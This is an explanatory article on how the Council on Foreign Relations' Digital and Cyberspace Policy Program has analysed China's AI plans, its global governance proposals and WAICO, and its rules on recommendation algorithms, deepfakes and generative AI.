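# The Council on Foreign Relations' Digital and Cyberspace Policy Program on China's AI strategy and regulation

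## The program, its writers and the Chinese policies they followed

The Digital and Cyberspace Policy Program is part of the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a US think tank, publisher and membership organization founded in 1921, with offices in New York and Washington. Its researchers study cyberattacks, internet governance, the power of technology companies and, increasingly, artificial intelligence (AI). Much of this work concerns China. In July 2017 the Chinese government published a national plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Since then the program's fellows and guest authors have tried to work out what the government wants from AI, why it regulates algorithms and chatbots so closely, and how close Chinese companies are to American ones in AI.

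These writers do not always agree. CFR takes no institutional positions on matters of policy, so the program has no house view of China, and an article from 2017 and an interview from 2025 may differ simply because two different people were talking. The Council on Foreign Relations' *2015 Annual Report* (2015) states this no-positions rule in its mission statement, and Irina Faskianos, a CFR vice president, repeated it in November 2026 when she opened the Council on Foreign Relations' *Global Rules and Risks Shaping AI Policy* (2026), a webinar for state and local officials. CFR's co-chairs also said in 2015 that it accepts no money from any government.

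### How the program began and who runs it

The program was running by 2014, when the Cyber Dialogue conference listed Adam Segal as the program's director. Segal's background was in China studies. He was CFR's senior fellow in that field at the time and had already written a book on Chinese high-technology firms.

In October 2014 Segal opened Net Politics, the CFR blog that published most of the program's short analyses. His first post covered attacks on power grids, the struggle over users' data and the dispute over who should govern the internet, but did not mention AI. In the 2015 annual report, Richard Haass, then CFR's president, said the program aimed to find rules and institutions that would encourage good behavior in cyberspace and discourage bad behavior. He compared the problem to the one nuclear weapons posed in the 1940s and 1950s, and thought it was harder in some ways because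 so many more actors could take part.

AI has since become one of the program's main subjects. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Digital and Cyberspace Policy Program* page now lists AI governance alongside threats to critical infrastructure and the fragmentation of the digital world. In June 2026 the page named four experts: Segal; Kat Duffy, senior fellow for digital and cyberspace policy; Jim Baker, senior fellow for strategic competition; and Tony Oweke, research fellow for AI. Segal was still director on December 2, 2026, when he appeared on *Are Tech Outages a Warning of an AI Pearl Harbor?* (2026), an episode of the Council's podcast *The President's Inbox*. He also still writes on China, though not only on its AI. In *The Cyber Gap*, a September 2026 report, Ferren, Segal and Doshi argue that the United States lacks the defenses and the credible deterrent to deal with Chinese hacking.

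According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Adam Segal* page, Segal was a senior advisor in the State Department's cyberspace bureau from April 2023 to June 2024. China issued its rules for generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content on request) and its proposal for global AI governance during those months. The program's news digest carried Duffy's name in October 2023. Her background is in digital rights. The Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Welcomes Kat Duffy as a Senior Fellow* describes two decades of work on technology, human rights and corporate responsibility, and mentions no specialism in China.

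By October 2026 Duffy also directed LEAD AI, a separate CFR program, according to CFR's *Your Students Asked About AI. A CFR Expert Answered*. LEAD AI has its own staff and receives money from three philanthropic organizations. CFR's *LEAD AI* page describes the program's subject as the deployment of AI and its effects on democracy and national security.

The blog also published writers from outside the program. Lorand Laskai, then a research associate in CFR's Asia studies program, wrote the blog's analysis of the 2017 plan as a guest.

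### CFR fellows outside the program

Chris McGuire, Michael Horowitz and Jessica Brandt also write about AI for CFR, but none of them was on the list of experts for Segal's program in June 2026.

McGuire, senior fellow for China and emerging technologies, joined CFR in November 2025. The Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Welcomes Chris McGuire as Senior Fellow for China and Emerging Technologies* (2025) places his research in a different CFR project, the China Strategy Initiative. From 2022 to 2024 he worked at the National Security Council, the White House's foreign policy staff, where he crafted and carried out the Biden administration's export controls on semiconductors, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Chris McGuire* page. Since October 2022 these controls have limited the sale to China of advanced AI chips and the tools for making them. When McGuire judges whether the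 controls work, he is judging his own policy, with a knowledge of its details that few others have.

Horowitz is harder to classify because he has been a CFR fellow twice. When he first joined in August 2021, the Council on Foreign Relations announced in *CFR Welcomes Michael C. Horowitz as Senior Fellow* (2021) that he would contribute to the Digital and Cyberspace Policy Program. He left for the Defense Department in 2022 and later returned as senior fellow for technology and innovation. The Council's second announcement, *CFR Welcomes Michael Horowitz and Prashant Yadav as Senior Fellows*, does not mention the program. His writing since his return is therefore best credited to a CFR fellow outside it.

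Brandt previously ran the US intelligence community's center on foreign influence operations. *CFR Welcomes Jessica Brandt and Michael Werz as Senior Fellows* lists her as senior fellow for technology and national security in CFR's general studies program.

The boundary is loose in practice. CFR credits the program's output to "the program and affiliated fellows" without naming the affiliates, and people on either side of the boundary often publish together.

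### Articles, digests and interviews

The program's writers have given their views on China in signed articles, a weekly news digest, and interviews or joint pieces with CFR colleagues. Some of these are much better evidence than others of what a writer thinks.

Signed articles deserve the most weight because the writer chose the question and can fairly be held to the answer. In *Beijing's AI Strategy*, Laskai compared a single plan's targets with the size of the industry at the time, and explained which parts he expected to fail and why the whole might succeed anyway. But the article is short, he wrote it within about a month of the plan's release, and it gives only his opinion, which Segal may not share.

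The digest, *Cyber Week in Review*, came out under Segal's name on six consecutive Fridays in the spring of 2015, according to a Council on Foreign Relations listing of his posts. The October 20, 2023, edition (Duffy, 2023) has five one-paragraph items. The first covers Xi Jinping's proposal for governing AI, and the second covers a tightening of US chip controls. The remaining three cover a plan by the social network X to charge new users in New Zealand and the Philippines a dollar a year, a warning about Chinese espionage from the heads of five allied intelligence agencies, and the FBI's seizure of North Korean websites.

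Almost all of this is reporting. It occasionally includes a judgment, such as the remark that Xi's proposal would create one of the largest forums on AI governance, but a paragraph is too short to argue for it. A digest is therefore decent evidence that something happened and that the program noticed, but weak evidence of a considered opinion. A topic's absence from a given week's digest doesn't show what the program thought of it.

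In the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek Upends AI Competition, With Adam Segal*, recorded in early 2025, the host James Lindsay questioned Segal about DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose cheap AI model had just alarmed American investors. Lindsay kept asking for plain explanations, so the interview is a good source for the concepts Segal uses, such as distillation (training one model on the answers of another) and diffusion (the spread of a technology through an economy, as distinct from its invention). Segal also acknowledged what he did not know, and said more than once that it was too early to tell.

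Segal said in the interview that DeepSeek had spent three hundred times the quoted six million dollars, but in the same sentence he put the total at about 1.3 billion dollars, which is nearer 220 times. He was repeating other people's estimates from memory, so the interview is a poor source for figures, though it is a sound guide to the direction of his thinking.

McGuire, Duffy, Vinh Nguyen, Horowitz, Segal and Brandt published "How 2026 Could Decide the Future of Artificial Intelligence" on January 12, 2026, according to a Council on Foreign Relations list of Segal's publications. Of the six, only Duffy and Segal were on the program's list of experts that June. A passage that carries one author's name can be read as that author's view, but unsigned text shows only what all six were willing to publish.

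In July 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations published *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, a survey in which Brandt, Segal and two research associates collected forecasts for 2035 from more than 350 people around the world. Over 80 percent rated the likely coherence of AI governance below 50 on a 100-point scale. Respondents split almost evenly on whether the most advanced AI would stay with two or three actors (46 percent) or spread to dozens (54 percent). These figures are the respondents' opinions, and Brandt and Segal are responsible only for the questions and commentary.

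### The Chinese policies and the bodies that issue them

Six Chinese documents come up again and again in the program's work:

- July 2017: The State Council issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan (the 2017 plan), with goals to 2030.
- March 2022: Rules took effect for recommendation algorithms, the software that chooses, ranks or prices what a user sees.
- January 2023: Rules took effect for deep synthesis, the Chinese legal term for text, images, sound or video that AI has made or altered, deepfakes included.
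- August 2023: The Interim Measures, a set of rules for generative AI services open to the public, took effect a month after their publication.
- October 2023: Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, China's proposal for international AI governance, at a forum in Beijing on the Belt and Road, its overseas infrastructure program.
- July 2025: China followed the Initiative with a Global AI Governance Action Plan, which it released at an AI conference in Shanghai.

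The State Council is China's cabinet. The premier leads it, the ministries answer to it, and its plans apply to the whole government. The Ministry of Science and Technology, which runs state research programs, had a particular interest in the 2017 plan. Laskai read the plan partly as the ministry's attempt to use a new AI Plan Implementation Office to regain control of high technology from other ministries and the scientists of the two national academies. He thought this could hurt innovation because it added a layer of bureaucracy with its own aims, and he noted that senior ministry officials had meddled in research funding before for short-term political reasons. Other interpretations of the ministry's motives are possible, but Laskai's is useful because it doesn't treat the Chinese government as a single actor.

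The rules for companies come mostly from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. The CAC is also the office of a Communist Party commission on cyberspace, so it serves the party as well as the state. Much of its work is policing what people can read and post online. It led the drafting of the rules on recommendation algorithms, deep synthesis and generative AI. Other agencies signed alongside it, and the choice of signatories is a clue to the purpose of each set of rules. The State Administration for Market Regulation, which handles competition, pricing and consumer protection, signed only the algorithm rules, which affect what shoppers pay. The Ministry of Science and Technology signed the Interim Measures on generative AI.

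### Plans, drafts and binding rules

Chinese official documents differ in force, and much confusion about the country's AI policy comes from treating them alike. A plan sets goals for officials, not rules that a company could break. Laskai explained that the central government often uses plans to tell the bureaucracy and local authorities the leadership's priorities, and that the 2017 plan contained few concrete steps. Officials may respond to a plan with money, industrial parks and policies of their own, although Shanghai and Tianjin already had policies to promote AI before the 2017 plan came out. A plan is therefore much better evidence of what the leadership wants than of what the country will achieve.

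A draft rule is a text that a regulator publishes for comment, typically for about a month. It is not binding, and the final version can differ considerably. The CAC published a draft on generative AI in April 2023 and softened it before issuing the Interim Measures that July. Commentary written between the two may describe duties that no company ever had. Duffy was suitably cautious about draft rules on ethics reviews in October 2023, writing that they "could prohibit" certain kinds of AI models.

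The algorithm rules, the deep synthesis rules and the Interim Measures have been binding since each took effect, and regulators can punish companies that do not comply. The word "interim" means that the authorities expect to revise the text later. All three rank below laws passed by the national legislature, and agencies can write and amend such rules much faster than the legislature can pass a statute.

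The Global AI Governance Initiative and the 2025 Action Plan are diplomatic proposals that China addressed to other governments. They create no legal duties for any state, including China.

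## What China's 2017 plan and 2023 global initiative say about its aims

The 2017 plan and the Global AI Governance Initiative are useful mainly as evidence of what China's leaders want. The program covered the plan in a full article by Laskai and the Initiative in one paragraph of Duffy's digest.

### Laskai's reading of the plan

Laskai asked what purpose the 2017 plan served, since almost everyone it was meant for was already working on AI when it came out. Scientists at the two national academies had begun several "megaprojects", and the internet companies Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent were investing heavily.

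Laskai saw the 2017 plan as both the Ministry of Science and Technology's bid for control and the central leadership's picture of how AI should spread through society. The latter would explain why the plan has many visions of the future but few instructions. It describes "smart courts" that use AI from evidence collection through trial, and a government that forecasts what the public will demand.

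Laskai expected most of the spectacular ideas to fail. He thought duller measures would probably matter more: industrial parks for AI companies, pressure on firms in every sector to build AI into their core operations, and schooling that prepares students to work with AI. These are standard tools of Chinese central planning, and he thought the government was betting on central planning as its main advantage.

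Laskai's case that the bet might pay off rests on a comparison of AI to electricity made by Andrew Ng, formerly Baidu's chief scientist. Laskai added a point from the researchers Miles Brundage and Joanna Bryson, that electrification took decades (the United States did not finish until 1950) and needed a great deal of state money. If AI spreads in the same way, a government that commits resources across society could come out ahead even if many of its projects fail.

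Later evidence gives some support to his emphasis on ordinary companies. By the end of 2025, more than 30 percent of Chinese manufacturers with a turnover of at least RMB 20 million had adopted AI, according to industry minister Li Lecheng, quoted in Xinhua's *China's core AI industry scale tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025* (2026). But "adopted" can mean very little, and nobody knows how many of these firms would have adopted AI without the plan.

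The Ministry of Science and Technology stayed active in AI but shared responsibility for it with other agencies. In March 2023 Segal reported in the digest that the ministry had launched a program with China's natural science foundation to promote AI in fields such as drug development and gene research. By then the CAC was leading on rules for companies, and the industry ministry is the one that announces the size of the AI industry. It is hard to say whether the extra bureaucracy hurt innovation, as Laskai feared.

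### Laskai's figures and the official count

Laskai put China's AI industry at about RMB 10 billion in 2017 and reported targets of RMB 400 billion by 2025 and RMB 1 trillion by 2030, which he called a tall order. The industry would have to grow fortyfold in eight years, or about 59 percent a year, to reach the 2025 target. It would then need to grow only about 20 percent a year to reach the 2030 target, so most of the difficulty lay in the years before 2025.

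DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) of the plan includes both targets. (DigiChina, a project now at Stanford University, translates and analyzes Chinese technology policy.) The plan also sets an earlier target for 2020 and separate targets for "related industries", neither of which Laskai mentioned.

| Year | Core AI industry | Related industries | Annual growth needed in the core industry |
|---|---|---|---|
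| 2020 | RMB 150 billion | RMB 1 trillion | about 147% from 2017 |
| 2025 | RMB 400 billion | RMB 5 trillion | about 22% from 2020 |
| 2030 | RMB 1 trillion | RMB 10 trillion | about 20% from 2025 |

The growth rates start from Laskai's RMB 10 billion and assume that the industry only just meets each target. Fifteenfold growth in the three years to 2020 looks unrealistic, so the State Council was probably counting much more than Laskai was. He did not explain what his figure covered.

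He also attached the phrase "world leader" to 2025, but the plan aims for only some technologies and applications to reach a world-leading level by then. Its target date for the industry as a whole is 2030.

According to Li, the core AI industry was worth more than RMB 1.2 trillion in 2025, three times the target for that year and more than the target for 2030. That is also 120 times Laskai's starting figure, which would mean growth of about 82 percent a year for eight years. At least part of the increase more likely comes from a change in what officials count.

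Other official figures give good reason for suspicion. In 2023, the state newspaper Global Times reported that the China Center for Information Industry Development, a research institute affiliated with the industry ministry, expected the core industry to pass RMB 600 billion in 2026. In April 2026, the same institute counted RMB 2 trillion for 2023 and RMB 4.77 trillion for 2025 (Ma, 2026, *China's AI core industry to hit 12.6t yuan by 2030*). The label had also changed, to "core industries for smart economy". Xi used almost the same label in July 2026 and gave the size of these industries as "at least" RMB 1 trillion.

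Statisticians are still working on a definition of the core AI industry. *Reflections and Practices on Statistical Monitoring of the Core Artificial Intelligence Industry* (2026), a conference paper, proposes one that covers computing services, data services, algorithmic models and "intelligent terminals", and includes trial calculations at the provincial level. Read broadly, "intelligent terminals" could include a lot of ordinary electronics.

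Still, China most likely met the 2025 target. Even Deloitte (2021), whose estimate for 2021 was only about RMB 206 billion, forecast more than RMB 500 billion by 2025. The margin means little, though, and revenue cannot show whether China is becoming the "primary AI innovation center" that is the plan's goal for 2030.

### What the plan's translators thought

The plan's translators published their own analysis, *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI*, on August 1, 2017 (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017). They wrote its three parts separately and did not all see the plan the same way.

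Rogier Creemers, of the Leiden Asia Centre, gave the interpretation that differed most from Laskai's. He said Chinese planners first identify the main tension of their historical period, then the smaller problems that follow from it. In 2017 the leadership saw the main tension as one between the nation's high material needs and its lagging productivity, which AI could help ease. Creemers therefore stressed domestic problems, such as the fast-rising cost of health care in an aging country, transport in big cities and unaccountable officials. Military modernization was one goal among others. He thought it was wrong to see the plan merely as a ploy for world domination, but he still took it seriously because drafting it had used up real political capital.

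Creemers was less impressed by the planning than Laskai, who wrote that China hoped to launch more "moonshot projects" than any other government could. Creemers replied, in effect, that a moonshot has one clear objective, while this plan was a wish list with few ideas for fulfilling it beyond spending money.

Paul Triolo and Graham Webster agreed with Laskai that the Ministry of Science and Technology was behind the plan, but described the ministry as losing influence. They doubted that government would lead China's AI development, since private companies had the data and could pay for the best people. They wrote that China would probably be among the world leaders in several applications by 2030, but perhaps not because of a government plan. This is a serious problem for Laskai's argument, which depends on the state's push making a difference.

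Elsa Kania's view was closer to the one Creemers warned against. She wrote that China's leaders saw AI as a core part of international competition and that China might surpass the United States. She also drew attention to the plan's provisions for sharing technology between civilian and military users.

The plan's text contains support for each reading. Its opening pages call AI a "new focus of international competition" and speak of a first-mover advantage. A few paragraphs later, it mentions population aging, environmental constraints and the use of AI to anticipate changes in public mood and keep society stable. Counting such passages won't settle which aim matters most because, as Creemers himself said, some phrases were there only to soothe parts of the bureaucracy. If so, the plan shows the range of things Chinese officials wanted but is a poor guide to their order of importance, which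 limits his own reading as much as Laskai's.

The two differ less than they first seem to. Laskai wrote of a "global race to dominate AI", but he also mentioned aging and scarce resources, and he never suggested that China wanted to dominate the world.

### The digest on the Global AI Governance Initiative

The 2017 plan includes a line about taking an active part in the global management of AI. The Initiative of October 2023 was a much fuller statement of what China wanted from other governments. Duffy's digest listed five aims:

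- ensuring that AI benefits human progress
- opposing exclusive groups that obstruct AI development in certain countries
- setting up a system to test AI and assess it by level of risk
- establishing an international institution to govern AI
- ensuring assistance for developing countries.

All five correspond to passages in the Chinese text, but the digest made the text's position on the institution sound firmer than it is. According to Huang's *Beijing's Vision of Global AI Governance*, a guest column for the newsletter ChinaTalk, China supported discussions "within the United Nations framework" about creating one.

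The digest also left out national sovereignty, which Huang thought would probably become a core tenet of China's AI diplomacy. China opposed using AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in other countries' internal affairs, and it attacked "unilateral coercive measures", which Huang linked to US limits on chip sales. The digest therefore doesn't show how much of the Initiative is about protecting the Chinese government's own position.

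The digest also said the Initiative was expected to bring together all 155 countries in the Belt and Road, without identifying who expected this. But the Initiative was a statement of principles, with nothing for countries to join. China's ambassador sent it to the UN Secretary-General for reference in the United Nations' *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2023). The digest seems to have wrongly treated the audience at the Belt and Road forum as members. China later founded an organization that countries could join, which is a fairer test of whether it can bring them together.

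### From a statement to an organization

In July 2025, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Premier Li Qiang presented the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' thirteen-point *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025). Most of the points concern development: data centers and power supply, open-source software, shared data and training for poorer countries. One, on safety, calls for testing for risks, sharing information about threats and preparing for emergencies. Another proposes platforms on which countries would recognize each other's safety assessments. The UN is to be the "main channel" for helping developing countries catch up.

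Li also proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at the conference. Twenty-nine countries established it a year later, signing its founding agreement on July 16, 2026. It had 37 members by August, according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, from SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese technical standards.

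The organization has 37 members, including China, which is less than a quarter of 155. The members include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, South Africa and Vietnam. Non-members include the United States, Japan, India, every EU country and Thailand, although Thailand's prime minister spoke at the conference that launched the organization. A Chinese official said privately that Beijing plans a vast expansion, mostly in the Global South, according to Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026).

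Countries have been more willing to support China's proposals when they require little commitment. In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted by consensus a Chinese-sponsored resolution linking AI with sustainable development and national sovereignty, according to *China's Pivot on Global AI* (Basu, 2026). A group of about eighty countries and UN entities, co-chaired by China and Zambia, proposed it. Basu wrote in May 2026 that developing countries had not backed Beijing's new institutions. By July the WAICO signatories had done so, but most developing countries still had not.

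Caixin Global's *China Launches Shanghai-Based AI Governance Body With 29 Founding Nations* (2026) notes that WAICO sits outside the UN system, which fits awkwardly with the Initiative's support for an institution within the UN framework. UN Secretary-General António Guterres nevertheless called the organization a "natural development" of the Initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). INSS (2026), an Israeli research institute, saw it as part of China's familiar habit of founding international bodies and then leading them.

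Xi opened the 2026 conference himself. According to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), he asked how people should get along with "thinking machines", insisted that AI must always stay under human control and offered developing countries 5,000 training places over five years. He also objected to "overstretching" national security in AI. In *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI*, Ng and Chan (2026) interpreted this as a complaint about US curbs on sharing technology.

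CFR fellows seem to have commented less on these steps than on American policy. When the Trump administration published its own AI plan in July 2025, CFR asked seven of its experts to assess it. According to the National Taxpayers Union's *The New US AI Action Plan's Missed Opportunity*, Duffy criticized the US plan for treating other countries as markets to capture for the sake of American supremacy. If she is right, China's offer of training and a say in AI governance will look better by comparison, whatever China's motives.

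### Influence, relief from US controls and safety

Many analysts think the motives are mostly selfish. *Keep an eye on China's AI governance offensive*, published on The Strategist, an Australian think tank's commentary site, calls Beijing's efforts "largely self-serving" and says they aim to catch up in the technology and export illiberal values. Basu expects China to use WAICO to agree on positions with its members and then promote them at the UN. Kendra Schaefer, a researcher at the consultancy Trivium China who contributed to DigiChina's *Forum* on the 2026 conference, thinks the organization is also a way to draw developing countries into using Chinese AI products.

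Much in the documents supports this. China repeatedly objects to US restrictions, from the Initiative to Xi's speech, and would gain directly if other governments took up those objections.

Huang accepted much of this in 2023 but still saw room for cooperation. China had proposed tiered risk testing, joint work against terrorists' misuse of AI and systems that people can monitor and trace, all of which resembled British and American proposals. By 2026 there was somewhat more evidence for this view. Rebecca Arcesati, of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, noted in the same DigiChina forum that Xi's speech contained his first known reference to a "loss of control" specific to AI. Xiaomeng Lu, of the consultancy Eurasia Group, suggested that the change came because Beijing can no longer treat the dangers of advanced models as remote now that Chinese models, which used to lag, are near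 the frontier.

Arcesati interpreted the phrase cautiously. "Control" in Chinese policy can also mean political control or a preference for domestic technology, and she was not sure that Xi shared the worries of safety researchers abroad. Translation makes the language even harder to interpret. Huang saw a possible shift toward practical concerns in the Initiative's official English version, which used "security" where earlier statements had used "safety". But the Chinese word *anquan* means both, and the 2025 Action Plan used "safety" again.

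A government could easily want influence, more chips and protection from dangerous AI all at once. More speeches and signatures won't show how much that protection matters to China. As Huang notes, China signed a UNESCO declaration in 2021 calling for an end to mass surveillance, which would have banned its own practices. Training places are also weak evidence, since they would serve a campaign for influence just as well as a wish to help.

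An action that disadvantaged Beijing would be better evidence. For example, it could let foreign experts help test the strongest Chinese models and publish the results even when they are bad. It could also tell Washington promptly about a serious AI accident while US export controls were still in force. If China offered such help only in return for chips, relief from the controls would look like the real aim. Arcesati suggests watching whether Xi's speech leads to more technical safety research in China or only to tighter control of companies.

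Limits on open-weight models would be harder to interpret. Chatham House cited reports in August 2026 that officials had discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether foreigners should be able to download their models. The motive could be safety or, as Arcesati noted, fear of losing know-how. Limits that applied only to models that had failed a danger test would point to safety, while limits that blocked only foreigners from downloading models would point to protecting know-how.

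So far WAICO looks more like a means of gaining influence than of improving safety. SESEC lists WAICO's three priorities as building up members' AI skills, matching suppliers with customers and supporting the UN's work. The founding agreement mentions reducing risks, but testing advanced models is not among the priorities. However, the organization had not settled its leadership by August, and few of its members have advanced models to test. Demanding safety commitments are more likely to come from talks between China and the United States, which Lu described as still taking shape.

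## Why China regulates algorithms and generated content

The Chinese government regulated AI very little in the first years after the 2017 plan, a period the Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes as one of heavy investment and rapid development. Since 2021, the CAC has issued binding rules, all of which require companies to keep their products in line with official values. Analysts disagree about how far the rules also serve other purposes.

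### The algorithm rules as competition policy

The program's fullest analysis is *Algorithms Become a Point of Emphasis in China's Antitrust Efforts*, a Net Politics post from January 2022. CFR's page names no author, so the argument should not be attributed to Segal. Many outside observers had stressed censorship, and the writer accepted that content control would always be a priority for the CAC, but thought the rules were also central to Beijing's efforts to control its technology giants.

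The best evidence for this is Article 15 of the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Internet Information Service Algorithm Recommendation Management Regulations* (2022), which bans companies from using algorithms to restrict other online services unreasonably or disrupt their normal operation. The agency added this article after publishing the first draft of the regulations in August 2021. The market regulator had proposed something similar that August, aimed at platforms that block links to their rivals.

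The writer also relied on Article 21, which deals with prices. Suppose two people look up the same hotel room on the same travel app at the same moment. One has booked through the app for years and rarely compares prices, and the app quotes her 600 yuan. The other is new, and the app quotes him 500. Article 21 forbids the difference if the app charges her more because her past purchases suggest that she will pay it. But the article bans only "unreasonable" differences and does not define the word, so the company might still defend the gap as a discount for new customers. Under Article 17, she can also switch off personalized recommendations or delete the tags that the app has attached to her.

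Chinese shoppers were complaining about such pricing well before the government's campaign against the technology giants. Han, Gao and Deng write in *Algorithmic Price Discrimination on Online Platforms and Antitrust Enforcement* that it was already a hot topic in early 2018. Article 21 may therefore reflect customers' anger as much as competition policy.

The post is less convincing on collusion. It presents Article 21 as a measure against companies that fix prices together, but a single seller can charge two customers different prices without colluding with a competitor. The post also argues that requiring companies to disclose how their algorithms work would expose collusion. But Article 16 requires them to disclose only an algorithm's basic principles, purpose and main mechanisms, which is probably too little to show that two companies' pricing systems are working together. The articles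 on disclosure, opting out and pricing all appear in a chapter on users' rights, and only Article 15 deals directly with competition between companies.

The overlap with the market regulator is stronger evidence. That agency co-signed the rules, and in February 2021 it had already restricted the use of algorithms to coordinate prices. China's highest court proposed closer scrutiny of the same practices in the month the post came out. In an interview for *How China Wants to Tame Tech's Use of Algorithms* (Schoenmakers, 2021), Rogier Creemers, one of the translators of the 2017 plan, interpreted the draft similarly. He thought the government was telling technology companies that it would no longer give them special treatment.

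The rules gave regulators little new power over competition, though. They set fines of up to RMB 100,000, a trivial sum for a technology giant, for breaches such as hiding how an algorithm works. They set no fine for breaches of Articles 15 and 21 and instead referred regulators to other laws. The main duties on content had no fine of their own either, so the penalties don't show which purpose mattered more. But without their own fines, the competition clauses depended on the market regulator's willingness to act, and Qian (2022), in *Applying Competition Law to Digital Platforms in China*, doubted whether it had the capacity or the right incentives.

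### Information control

Matt Sheehan, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, gave more weight to censorship. In *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023), he wrote that information control is a central goal of all three sets of rules, but that they also do many other things.

Sheehan traced the phrase "algorithmic recommendation" in Chinese state media back to a party backlash against ByteDance in 2017. The company's news apps used algorithms to decide what each user saw, and the party feared losing its ability to set the public agenda. The final rules reflect this fear. Article 6 requires companies to spread "positive energy", and Article 11 requires them to show content that fits mainstream values on home pages, in lists of popular searches and in pop-up windows.

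Other concerns came in later. Meituan and Ele.me, which controlled almost 98 percent of China's food delivery market, used algorithms to set delivery times that drivers often could not meet, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2022). Journalists and academics documented the drivers' conditions, and the CAC included protections for workers' pay, hours and rest. According to Sheehan, the clauses on competition and price discrimination were added in much the same way during the 2021 crackdown on large platforms.

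Sheehan and the CFR writer both connect the competition clauses with the events of 2021, and neither thinks the rules are only about censorship. They disagree about which purpose came first and which matters most. The CFR writer sees the rules as the latest step in an antitrust battle, while Sheehan sees them as an information control project to which officials added other concerns.

Sheehan has the better evidence because he traced the rules to their origins, while the CFR post relied mostly on their final text and timing. The algorithm registry, a government database created by the rules, also supports his account. Companies must register any algorithm that can influence public opinion or mobilize people, whatever their market share. They have found this laborious, and some had to make more than five filings for one app. If competition had been the main concern throughout, the market regulator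 would probably have signed the later rules too.

Still, the rules continue to address competition. In November 2024 the CAC announced a campaign against unfair online pricing and "information cocoons", in which algorithms keep showing people more of the same, according to Semafor's *Beijing renews crackdown on Chinese tech companies' use of algorithms* (2024). The CAC, an internet censor, was now also policing discounts, which is close to what the CFR writer had predicted.

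The two purposes are also hard to separate in practice. A company whose algorithm decides what hundreds of millions of people read has both commercial power and a kind of political power, so a government that distrusts one has good reason to distrust the other.

### Labels, consent and checks for deep synthesis

The deep synthesis rules are easier to interpret because the harm they address is clearer. Sheehan found that the party had identified deepfakes as a threat by 2019, and that the technology company Tencent popularized "deep synthesis" as a blander name for them. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Provisions on the In-depth Synthesis Management of Internet Information Services* (2022) impose duties at several stages:

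- Before use, the provider must verify each user's real identity, for example through a phone number.
- If a tool edits faces or voices, the provider must prompt users to notify the people concerned and get their separate consent.
- The provider must check both what users enter and what the system produces, by software or by hand, and report illegal content to the authorities.
- Everything the system makes must carry a mark that doesn't interfere with its use. Where content could mislead the public, such as a cloned voice or a swapped face, it also needs a prominent label.
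- Nobody may remove or hide these marks.

Some of this would be uncontroversial in a democracy. The consent rule helps people whose faces appear in fake videos, whatever the government's motives. But the same rules forbid using the technology to damage the country's image, and the identity checks make it easier to find anyone who does.

The program published little or nothing about these rules at the time. The CAC posted them on December 11, 2022. Segal's digest for that week did not mention them, although it reported that Chinese telecom operators were deleting travel data from COVID-tracking apps. His digest of January 6, 2023, the last before the rules took effect, did not mention them either.

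### How the generative AI rules changed

The CAC finalized the rules five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and soon decided that they did not deal adequately with chatbots. On April 11, 2023, it published draft rules for generative AI.

Segal's April 14 digest correctly described this text as "draft guidelines" from the CAC in an item about Alibaba's new chatbot. But another item, about American plans for AI rules, wrongly said that China had "passed new rules" requiring companies to undergo a government security review before releasing a chatbot.

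The Library of Congress's *China: Generative AI Measures Finalized* (2023) describes the main differences between the draft and the final text. Sheehan also covers them, as does *China's censors back down on generative AI* (2023), from the Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS).

| Subject | April 2023 draft | July 2023 Interim Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Research and internal use | No exemption | Exempt if the public cannot use the service |
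| Training data | Providers must ensure that it is true and accurate | Providers must take effective measures to improve its accuracy |
| Security assessment | Every provider, before a public launch | Only services that can influence public opinion or mobilize people |
| Users' identities | Providers must register real names | No such clause |
| Fine | Up to RMB 100,000 | None in the text |

The change on training data was probably the most valuable to companies. Developers train chatbots on billions of pieces of text, and no company could guarantee that all of them were true. The draft would also have required every source to comply with the government's information controls, according to The New York Times' *Move Fast, but Obey the Rules* (2026). Early Chinese models drew on foreign ones such as Meta's Llama, whose training data included Wikipedia and Reddit, so the requirement would have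 delayed companies by months.

Other concessions were smaller than they look. The deep synthesis rules, which cover systems that generate text, still require providers to check users' identities. The Interim Measures also give providers the legal responsibilities of online content producers.

MERICS concluded that the CAC had learned it must balance censorship against technological development. This was one of the first times the agency had regulated a field so important to competition with the United States, and US export controls had already made advanced chips harder to get. MERICS also thought that China's rules were driven by more than censorship, since officials worried about scams, addiction and AI-written drug prescriptions too. It did not expect the rules to stop innovation.

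The changes fit this interpretation well. The CAC relaxed the rules where the public would never see the result, such as in research and industrial uses, but kept regulating chatbots that anyone can use. It is less clear who persuaded the CAC. MERICS stressed public comments and industry concerns, but six other agencies, including the science and industry ministries, signed the final version, so pressure from inside the government may have mattered just as much.

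The final text gives "equal importance to development and security", as translated by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2023). This wording supports MERICS's view that the CAC was making a trade-off. It does not support critics of Sheehan who might think censorship had become secondary, and a company still has a problem if its chatbot generates the wrong content about the party.

### Labeling and enforcement since 2025

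Regulators have specified the labeling duties in more detail. Since September 1, 2025, AI-made content has needed a hidden mark in the file's metadata, and a visible label too if it might confuse people. A mandatory national standard sets out how to apply both. Platforms must check for the hidden marks, let users declare that they used AI, and add a warning when software detects signs of AI use.

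Yu Yonghe, a CAC official, said in February 2026 that labels show what is AI-generated, who made it and where it came from, according to Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China's AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules*. Knowing who made the content and where it came from would help the police catch satirists as well as fraudsters.

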